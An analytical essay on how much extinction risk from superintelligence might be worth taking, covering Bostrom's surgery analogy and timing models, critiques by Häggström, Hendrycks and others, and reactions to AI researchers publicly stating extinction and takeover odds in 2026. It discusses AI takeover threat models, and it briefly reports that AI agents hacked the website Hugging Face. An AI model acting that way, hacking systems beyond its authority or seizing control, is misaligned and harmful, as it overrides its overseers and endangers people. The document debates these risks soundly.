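The highest risk worth taking depends only on the ratio between the two futures. If life after a successful launch would be k times as good as life without AI, that risk is 1 − 1/k. The exact length of a very long life therefore makes little difference. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (November 2026) reported Bostrom's estimate of the lifespan as 1,200 to 1,400 years, and even with the lower figure, the highest risk worth taking is almost 97%.

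Bostrom's moral case is that doing without superintelligence is also deadly, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building it to a heart patient having bypass surgery, where other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may live a few more months without surgery. The operation could kill him on the table, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health.

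### How long to wait

A patient may also put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. In his later models, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time while people go on dying of other causes. If r is the rate at which the risk falls, his equations imply that life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. Average life expectancy would then be about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. After a wait of 50 years the risk would be under 4%, but life expectancy would be only about 414 years, because most people alive at the start would have died before the launch.

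Bostrom then adds complications. One is that people may prefer benefits that come sooner. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. Another is that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects a long life. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He makes only a mild allowance for this, which on its own lowers the limit from 97% to about 93%.

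Bostrom also doubts that safety research would proceed at a steady rate. Researchers could learn most quickly in the first weeks or months after a superintelligent system existed, because they could then test the system itself. Progress might stay fast for about another year and then slow down. For many initial levels of risk, the best plan in this model is to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

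In another version, nobody knows the risk, and researchers learn about it from tests. A system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of killing everyone. A system with a 95% risk fails almost every time, but a few tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, since those systems pass nine and eight times in ten. Testing still helps, because it allows an early launch after repeated passes and a longer wait after repeated failures.

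Better medicine developed without superintelligence would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident such medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now.

Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as moving the work to secret military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. He thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions.

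### Whose risk of death

The timing model assumes that people have a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. But only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are decades from death. The model therefore overstates the deaths caused by a short delay by a factor of about three.

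The table shows how much this matters when the AI risk falls by a twentieth each year. The last column gives the level at which another year of waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Who | Yearly chance of dying without AI | Launch when the AI risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 32% |
| World population, at 170,000 deaths a day | 0.75% | 12% |
| Someone aged about 85 | 10% | 66% |
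| Someone aged about 30 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

These limits apply only at current death rates. The 30-year-old's limit would rise with age, and the world's would rise as the people now alive grew older. Even so, a correction that leaves Bostrom's reasoning intact removes much of the case for launching at a risk of 32%.

Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner. He mostly rejects the opposing view that people who die before about 70 are unlucky while those who live longer gain little more, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that old age seems to be worth little only while it brings illness and loneliness.

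Other assumptions may make the gamble look better than it is. In the model, a failed launch kills everybody quickly, but a powerful AI, or the people controlling it, could keep others alive in misery. If failure meant a life as long as success would bring, and as bad as that life would be good, the limit would drop from 97% to 49%. Readers also pointed out that long lives might go only to the rich. But even if only half the population got 1,400 years and the rest still got 40, the average would be 720 years and the limit would only fall to about 94%.

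### When the benefit is money

Economists had already calculated how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In 2024, Charles Jones of Stanford published a model in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. According to Bostrom's summary, how long it is best to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off.

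Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below ten, because a 1% chance of losing something worth ten times your consumption cancels out a 10% rise. As people get richer, additional goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises. Once it reaches ten, a planner would switch the AI off.

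| What doubling consumption does for welfare | Years to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same amount | 40 | 33% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last | 2.4 | 2.4% |

In the first case, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the second, no amount of wealth could raise their welfare by more than a sixth, so they should refuse any single gamble with an extinction risk above 14%. If extra consumption added still less to welfare, the acceptable risk would fall close to zero.

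Nobody knows which row describes people best, and the same person might fit the first row while poor and the third when rich. All the rows are plausible, but their results differ by a factor of 14, so a government could not responsibly pick one and treat its result as a safe level of risk.

Longer lives change the result because they add years, while greater wealth only adds goods to the same years. Bostrom reports that in Jones's model, the total risk worth taking is much higher if AI can reduce death rates. Bostrom's own high limits on acceptable risk therefore depend on AI bringing medical advances. Someone who expects AI to make people richer but not to cure ageing has much less reason to accept the risk.

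### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In a footnote, he says the chance of extinction could also be read as the share of the population expected to die when superintelligence is launched. After he posted the paper on an online forum, one commenter used that footnote to argue against him. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years of life. The simple model rates this the same as a 97% chance that everybody dies and a 3% chance that everybody gets 1,400 years. Most people would find the first deal horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the second worse, because the first leaves survivors who could have descendants.

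The commenter concluded that the paper had mainly given arguments to a small and probably malevolent group who would accept such a deal. Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He said the later models included some of what the first left out, but still omitted a good deal. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equally good or bad. A lottery would also leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

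His first answer is correct, but the commenter replied that the argument works just as well at 32%, the risk at launch in the nine-year example. The second answer is a problem for Bostrom's own case, because if killing people is worse than letting them die, then launching a system that may kill everyone is worse than letting people die of old age. The surgery comparison avoids this problem only because patients agree to their operations.

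Other commenters attacked the decision to count only living people. Some compared it to a sociopath's willingness to kill anyone to stay alive. The comparison is unfair because the calculation gives every living person equal weight, and many philosophers hold that morality is about helping people who exist, not about creating more of them. Bostrom answered that he sees this view as one component of ethics worth studying separately, not as the correct view all things considered. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. A critic replied that governments plan decades or centuries ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

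A small amount of such concern makes a large difference to the model's results. The commenter with the 97% deal changed the model so that people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example that starts at a 50% risk, they would launch after almost 22 years instead of nine, and the risk of extinction would be 16% instead of 32%.

Bostrom had shown in a 2003 article that, once future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. His 2026 paper left future generations for later work, and he told the forum that he might never get to it. Someone who reads only that paper could easily miss how much the omission matters.

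### The consent that nobody asked for

The angriest extended reply came from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he discusses the paper and an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He writes that both argue for speeding up AI, which "given the present circumstances, I find abhorrent."

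His main complaint is about consent. He admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban and is probably too much to ask, but he thinks it reasonable to want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He calls Bostrom's silence on the matter shockingly elitist. In a paper the year before, he compared OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with the first atomic test. In both cases, those in charge went ahead after a report that called the danger unlikely and asked for further research.

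Häggström also expects that few people would accept the gamble. He thinks the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth living to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. The Australian survey partly supports him. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, although they were offered 20 years rather than several centuries.

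The consent objection is the best one critics have raised against the paper, because no correction to the numbers would answer it. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably lengthen the patient's life. In the table above, the 85-year-old and the 30-year-old want launches at very different levels of risk, so a single decision for everyone would override somebody.

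Majority consent doesn't fully solve this problem. A vote to launch would still expose the minority who opposed it, as well as young children who could not vote. Bostrom's supporters could reply that a vote to wait would also bind people who will die during the delay and might have been saved. But if people wait too long, their successors can still launch, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. That is a good reason to ask for more agreement before a launch than before a delay.

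Häggström was also angry at how Bostrom presented the result. He predicted that Bostrom, if challenged, could say he was only calculating what follows from one moral view, while readers went away thinking he had recommended speed. Bostrom does disclose the restriction in his subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People," and explains early on that he is leaving out future generations. But he also says flatly in the abstract that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery and not like Russian roulette, which is true only if nobody's interests count except those of living people. Häggström said the thought of policymakers reading the paper gave him nightmares.

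### Double or nothing with the Earth

Counting future people does not always lead to caution. In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing.

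The expected number of Earths after one round is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so someone who cares only about the expected total should accept the bet. By the formula above, doubling the value of the world justifies a risk of up to 50%, and Cowen's 49% is just below that. The same reasoning applies after each win, because the odds never change.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if it is | Expected number of Earths |
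|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

After ten rounds the expected number has risen by 22%, but the chance that anyone is alive to benefit is only about one in 840. Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would gamble himself out of existence. Bankman-Fried answered, after some caveats, that the game might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence. FTX collapsed later that year, a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and critics have often cited the exchange as a clue to his character.

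The table is a good argument against maximizing an expected total, but a person can still calculate and reject the game. A second Earth may be worth less than the first, just as a second million dollars is worth less than the first million, which would give a player a mathematical reason to stop. The game also matters less to Bostrom's paper than it may seem, because he describes a single launch. He would face Cowen's problem if developers took a new gamble with each more powerful model.

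A similar problem comes up when people compare the risk with ordinary deaths. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people means 82 million expected deaths, about as many people as die from all causes in 16 months. Some advocates of speed conclude that a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. A critic pointed out that if humanity accepted a 1% risk every year on this basis, it would have about a 63% chance of going extinct within a century.

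### Utilitarians at AI companies

Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, accuses people at the leading AI companies of being willing to take such gambles for the benefit of nonhuman minds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. He criticizes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems can be happy and could eventually vastly outnumber people, a utilitarian might conclude that their happiness outweighs human survival.

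Some effective altruists argue that an AI that replaced humanity might build a thriving civilization of its own, which could make the case for delaying AI much weaker. The usual case is that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a tiny reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. But if the AI civilization were worth 90% as much as a human one, a 10% risk of extinction would reduce the expected value of the future by 1% instead of 10%. A prominent defender of this argument still calls human extinction a devastating tragedy, mainly because of the people who would die.

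Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at the companies would accept some risk of extinction if the alternative limited what AI could become, though he grants that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction itself. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought AI systems would govern better might then release systems able to take over, with no guarantee that humans would survive.

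Hendrycks considers these utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists, who welcome AI as humanity's natural successor. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, once said it would be "OK" if humans went extinct, provided they really were holding the universe back. Hendrycks thinks such remarks alarm people, while utilitarians sound compassionate. He cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive.

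The essay gives little evidence that any of this influences what companies do. Critch's figures are one researcher's impressions. Hendrycks also lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect senior people at Anthropic with effective altruism, but a person can have such ties and still reject the conclusion he fears. He proposes that the government eventually block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies, which would penalize people for their moral beliefs. A rule about who may release a powerful system would address the same danger without depending on anyone's moral beliefs.

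No one Hendrycks names appears to have answered him publicly. On an effective altruist forum, the post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* recommended his essay as a fair version of a common complaint. One commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian may favour human control because AI systems might be unable to feel, or might suffer. They also objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. Another argued that a person who wants a universe of happy AI systems still has to work out how to control them, since an AI with the wrong goals would not make anyone happy. A third doubted this, because an AI could serve its own wellbeing very well after killing everybody.

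Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, which holds that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to them. A commenter objected that, under the theory's published weights, a family dog counts for about three quarters as much as all strangers from different cultures combined. This is a serious problem because Hendrycks recommends the theory as close to common sense.

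Bostrom's paper gives no weight to humans or AIs that do not yet exist, while the utilitarian reasoning that Hendrycks attacks gives them full weight. Both approaches can lead to accepting a large risk of extinction, so critics could hardly fix the problem by insisting on one correct list of whose lives to count. The demand for consent applies to either calculation.

### Which objections resemble a taboo

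Most of the published criticism of Bostrom calls for a different calculation. Critics wanted him to include future generations, fates worse than death, and other ways of extending life, such as better medicine or preserving the dead by freezing. The commenter who reprogrammed his model wanted to show how much including future generations would change the result. Häggström instead demands a vote, and no change in the numbers would satisfy him. But he doesn't treat the trade as unthinkable, since he would let humanity take the risk if enough people agreed to it.

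The five signs of a taboo reaction mostly point the same way. People with a taboo would condemn someone for making the comparison, even if that person then chose survival. Jones compared human survival with consumption, a very clear taboo trade-off, and under many assumptions the planner in his model switches the AI off early. His work seems to have caused no outrage, though few people outside economics will have read it. We can't tell whether Bostrom's long deliberation made him look worse, because nobody has shown readers a shorter version with the same conclusion.

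People who were indifferent to quantity would be as angry at a 1% risk as at a 97% risk. Häggström thinks ordinary people would refuse even 1%, but his own complaint mentions 95%, and he used the word "abhorrent" about speeding up AI in present circumstances. The commenter with the 97% deal refused to trade, saying it would stay horrible whatever benefits the survivors received. But a bigger benefit did not make the commenter angrier, whereas offers of money did make the Israeli settlers and Palestinian students angrier.

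Describing a choice as life against life should calm people who are reacting to a taboo. Bostrom's paper did this from the beginning, citing 170,000 deaths a day and comparing the launch of AI to an operation on a heart patient, but many readers were angry anyway. They disputed the description because a launch seemed to them less like operating on a willing patient than like killing some people so that others could live longer. The paper doesn't say who would give consent.

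Two reactions come closer to a taboo on the calculation itself. The commenter with the 97% deal also compared looking for an ideal launch date to working out the best time to commit an atrocity. Häggström criticised Bostrom's choice of what to study and publish first, much as Dennis Flanagan of Scientific American had refused to print Herman Kahn's reply on nuclear war. But Flanagan did not want the analysis at all, while Häggström objected that Bostrom had finished the half that favours speed and postponed the half that favours caution.

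## AI researchers who gave odds of extinction in 2026

In September 2026, employees of Anthropic, a company that hopes to build superintelligence, gave odds of human extinction from AI and went on working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Some readers were angry that he could believe this and stay, while others thought he had made the number up or was helping to sell the company's products. Bostrom, by contrast, had no superintelligence to launch, and most of his critics wanted him to do a different calculation.

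### A resignation and a reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that executives who try to sound sensible in the press had told him in private that they were afraid. He gave no odds of extinction. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under but did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our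 lives*.

Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" After giving his estimate, he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Hubinger also said he thought the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported this, but many people will have seen only the first post.

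Hubinger's estimate was far above the 0.38% by 2100 that proven forecasters had given in 2022, but ordinary among famous people in AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several earlier estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly," which is a vaguer outcome than extinction.

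Coxon's post reached far more people than earlier resignations had. It passed 100 million views within days, and the copy in Geudens's *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’* (2026) showed 167 million by September 12. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

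Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was good, because most Americans had turned against new data centers that spring. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points to the summer's news that OpenAI's agents had hacked the website Hugging Face. He also notes that The Wall Street Journal had the story before Coxon posted it. People may believe a warning because they keep hearing it, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

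### What the angriest critics wrote

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, replied the next day in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers believed they were building a weapon of mass destruction, probably could not prevent its accidental release, and had "declared that they have no interest in stopping." Neither Hubinger nor Marks said that in the posts he quoted. Newport seems to have inferred it from their continuing to work at Anthropic.

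Newport told readers that all of this should make them angry. He approved of a call by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggested that Congress might act next. But he doesn't believe in the danger Hubinger described. He thinks agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own. He worries instead about companies giving such agents hacking tools, removing their safeguards and leaving them to run unsupervised for days, which he compares to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square. In a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that the researchers seemed "willing to risk a digital holocaust to realize their futurist vision." One reader replied that he was underrating the technology, since models that had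 scored no better than 2% on a hard reasoning test early in the year had solved it by September.

The left-wing magazine Current Affairs ran the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Taken literally, this rule would require even a company that put the odds at one in a billion to withdraw its product, which makes it look like a protected value. But in the line below the headline, the magazine asks why "ruthless private companies" should have so much power over the future, a question that would matter even if the risk of extinction were zero.

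The most personal attack came from a pseudonymous blogger in *It's So Powerful, It Will Kill You* (I Am Dark Ink, 2026). The blogger imagines Bob, an Anthropic engineer who plays foosball at work and chats about how his job could end the world. In the blogger's view, Bob must be a psychopath, a liar who doesn't believe what he says, or a man for whom becoming very rich is "worth the death of other people's children." Eastern Eye was less interested in the odds and thought the most alarming part of Hubinger's post was his admission that Anthropic had no sufficient plan.

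### Higher odds in October and November

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher figure in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay for TIME, he put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He wrote that he was "not claiming precision." He chose a figure near even odds because researchers still disagree about the most basic questions. He also called for an immediate pause in AI development.

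In September, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave odds for a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. In November, he told the audience at his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. The table shows which outcome each speaker gave odds for.

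| Speaker | Month | Odds | Of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Christiano | September | 4% | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year |
| Christiano | September | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years |
| Irving | October | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI | Not stated |
| Christiano | November | About 10% | AI takeover | The next year |
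| Christiano | November | Maybe 20% | Misaligned AI leaves you dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage | 1 year |
| Christiano | November | A coin flip | AI takeover, if developers build AI as fast as they can | Not stated |

Only Hubinger and Irving gave odds of extinction. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems make the decisions that matter and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but he distinguishes this from everyone dying. Constantin (2026) reports the 10% estimate of takeover risk in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

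Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, began by suggesting that a coin toss might be the best odds humanity gets over the next year or so, although Christiano had given those odds only for the fastest kind of development. Christiano's one-year estimate for roughly the same event rose from 4% to 10% in two months, which supports his warning in September that the numbers were not stable.

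### Keeping the job

If the anger came from a taboo trade-off, critics would reason that anyone who gives odds of extinction and keeps working has decided that something is worth the risk. The blogger who invented Bob weighs a salary against children's lives, much as Tetlock's group weighed a hospital's budget against Johnny's life. Newport comes close to this with the phrase about a digital holocaust, but weighs lives against a vision of the future instead of money.

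However, staying at an AI company is weak evidence that someone finds the odds acceptable. Many people at these companies believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose an employee believes the risk of extinction is 10% if their company stays in the race and 12% if it leaves the field to a careless rival. On those figures, staying cuts the expected death toll by 164 million, so the employee isn't trading lives for anything. But people at the rival may believe the same about their own company. Then both companies race, although the risk might be only 1% if neither did.

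Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast competitors, but that he expected a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

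Others accused the speakers of hypocrisy. Wilkins wrote that Christiano's actions undermined his position and asked why people who believed such things were not ripping the wires out of the walls. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke reports a blunter version of the charge, that anyone who really believed this would be bombing data centers. He answers that many researchers think an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, and that somebody will build it anyway.

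Christiano wrote that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and he joined the board's safety committee, which has formal authority to halt the release of a model. Several commenters on his statement accepted the odds but doubted the plan. One pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company, which can happen without any release. Another resigned from a group Christiano belonged to, arguing that ties to OpenAI had made safety researchers less honest in the past. These critics thought he was sincere but feared that his seat on the committee would stop him from voicing these views.

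Coxon had acted in line with his words, so anyone who objected only to hypocrisy should have had little against him. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, praised him for giving up his Anthropic shares. But according to Interconnects, others in the AI world attacked him personally.

### A number without data

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the engineer Jake Gold objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the COVID-19 debates had past outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to warn people without giving a number.

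Axios reported that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given those odds of a crash for its next aircraft. Tom's Hardware joked that the odds of extinction were slightly below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs, but sports forecasters have decades of games to learn from, and AI researchers have no comparable record. Arthur Compton's figure of three in a million for the atomic bomb sounded much more exact than 10%, but according to Hans Bethe, Compton made it up.

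But if researchers use only words, one who thinks the chance is 0.01% and another who thinks it is 10% could both call it "a serious risk," although the expected death toll would be 820,000 in the first case and 820 million in the second. Gold's test also applies to people who dismiss the danger. Lambert calls estimates of annihilation useless and then puts the probability so low that "it isn't worth discussing," which is an estimate based on the same lack of data. A range with an explanation would be better than silence, as it would have been for the EPA's dollar values. Irving and Christiano did part of this by saying what their numbers were not.

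Coxon's experience suggests that leaving out the number would not have satisfied everyone. Forlini complained that he offered no proof and no examples that regulators could act on. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear."

### Extinction as a sales pitch

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI whatever the speakers intend. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that investors who have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and that a warning that AI could wipe out civilization implies it can also handle ordinary tasks such as answering email. He allows that the risks may be real and says the message can be "both alarmist and advertising."

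According to Axios, many people treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Critics also said AI companies wanted regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. In October, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning* that Anthropic had told investors its own work might destroy humankind. The disclosure is weak evidence of marketing, because American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks.

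The evidence that the speakers were sincere is stronger. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Christiano wrote that he had none. In 2023, long before he joined the board, he warned of a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario" (Fortune, 2023). Goedecke points out that people in this circle have been publishing the same fear since at least 2008, when they had nothing to sell. The post also prompted calls for bans and treaties, which an advertising campaign would be unlikely to seek.

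None of this refutes Serazio, whose claim is about the effect of the warnings. Testing it would mean checking whether people who hear the warnings become more willing to buy AI products or invest in AI companies.

### What would separate the explanations

Experimenters could have participants read about a researcher who says publicly that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone and keeps building it, then change one detail of the story at a time. The table shows how participants' anger should change if only one of the four explanations were true.

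| Change to the story | Taboo trade-off | Hypocrisy | False precision | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He says "a serious risk" and gives no number | Same | Same | Less | Same |
| He never speaks publicly, and the estimate comes out in his leaked diary | Same | Less | Less | Less |
| He quits without any shares, then gives the estimate | Less | Less | Same | Less |
| He expects much greater benefits for everyone if AI goes well | More | Same | Same | Same or more |

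The diary is the most useful change, because only the taboo account predicts that people would be just as angry. A memo like Ford's is the nearest real case, since nobody wrote it to impress the public.

The table leaves out an ordinary explanation. People may be angry, as Häggström was with Bostrom, because the researcher knowingly endangers them without their consent, in which case they would be just as angry after reading the diary. The last row would help test this, because someone who objects to a reckless gamble should mind it a little less if the prize for everyone is larger, whereas someone defending a sacred value should become angrier, as in the Israeli-Palestinian studies.

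Newport's essays best fit the objection that the companies are reckless. He calls OpenAI's hacking experiments negligent and argues that the companies could stop building the dangerous agents and lose almost no revenue. A person who thought the comparison itself shameful would have no reason to mention revenue. The blogger's contempt for Bob fits the taboo account better, but the blogger also suspects that Bob is lying. One person can hold several of these objections at once, and the critics rarely say which they would drop if the facts changed.

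The September posts do not settle the question either, because the speakers differed in too many ways. Hubinger gave a number and stayed, while Coxon left without giving one. Irving gave a much higher number than Hubinger and asked for a pause, but he did so in an essay weeks after the first shock.

People may forgive AI researchers for giving a figure that turns out too high, as participants in the experiments by Graso and her colleagues forgave the scientist who overestimated the epidemic. But that scientist wasn't adding to the danger, as AI researchers may be.

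### The case for saying the odds aloud

Coxon complained that executives softened in public what they feared in private. On this view, the public already faces the risk, and a researcher who keeps quiet only takes away people's chance to object. Christiano gave a similar reason for his figures, calling them a way of "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is." Axios admitted that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings, but thought readers, especially members of Congress, needed to know what AI's creators believed.

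The Ford case supports this defence, because Pinto buyers never had the chance to object, whereas anyone who reads Hubinger's post can vote, protest or cancel a subscription. Punishing candour may also teach companies to stop writing things down, as Viscusi suspected had happened at General Motors.

Gold would reply that unsupported fear does harm too, and he agrees with the software engineer Bryan Cantrill that technologists who spread it are irresponsible. That is a fair objection to careless numbers, but it would be odd to want researchers who sincerely believe their estimates to hide them. Researchers who are honest about a risk can still be blamed for helping to create it, just as a mechanic who tells passengers that the brakes may fail can still be blamed for sending out the bus.

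### What the public says

Stating odds does not seem to be taboo in itself, since the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed gave their own when asked.

Worry about AI was widespread by autumn 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll published on October 8 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. These polls measured fear of the technology and its pace, and a person can be frightened by Hubinger's estimate and still be grateful that he gave it.

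A year earlier, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had found that warnings of extinction were a poor way to get people to act. In the study, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, though adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

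Trippenbach and his co-authors think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Participants in the test were choosing between slogans, so the ranking shows only that extinction moved them less than jobs did, not that it left them unmoved. The test is therefore compatible with the response to Coxon, which looks like a counterexample. By September 2026 people also had a concrete example in the attack on Hugging Face, and a view on X takes much less effort than writing to a representative.

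The same paper reports a survey in five countries that is more relevant to the anger. In June 2025, 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Many people who read Hubinger's post in 2026 may therefore have distrusted his employer before they saw his number.
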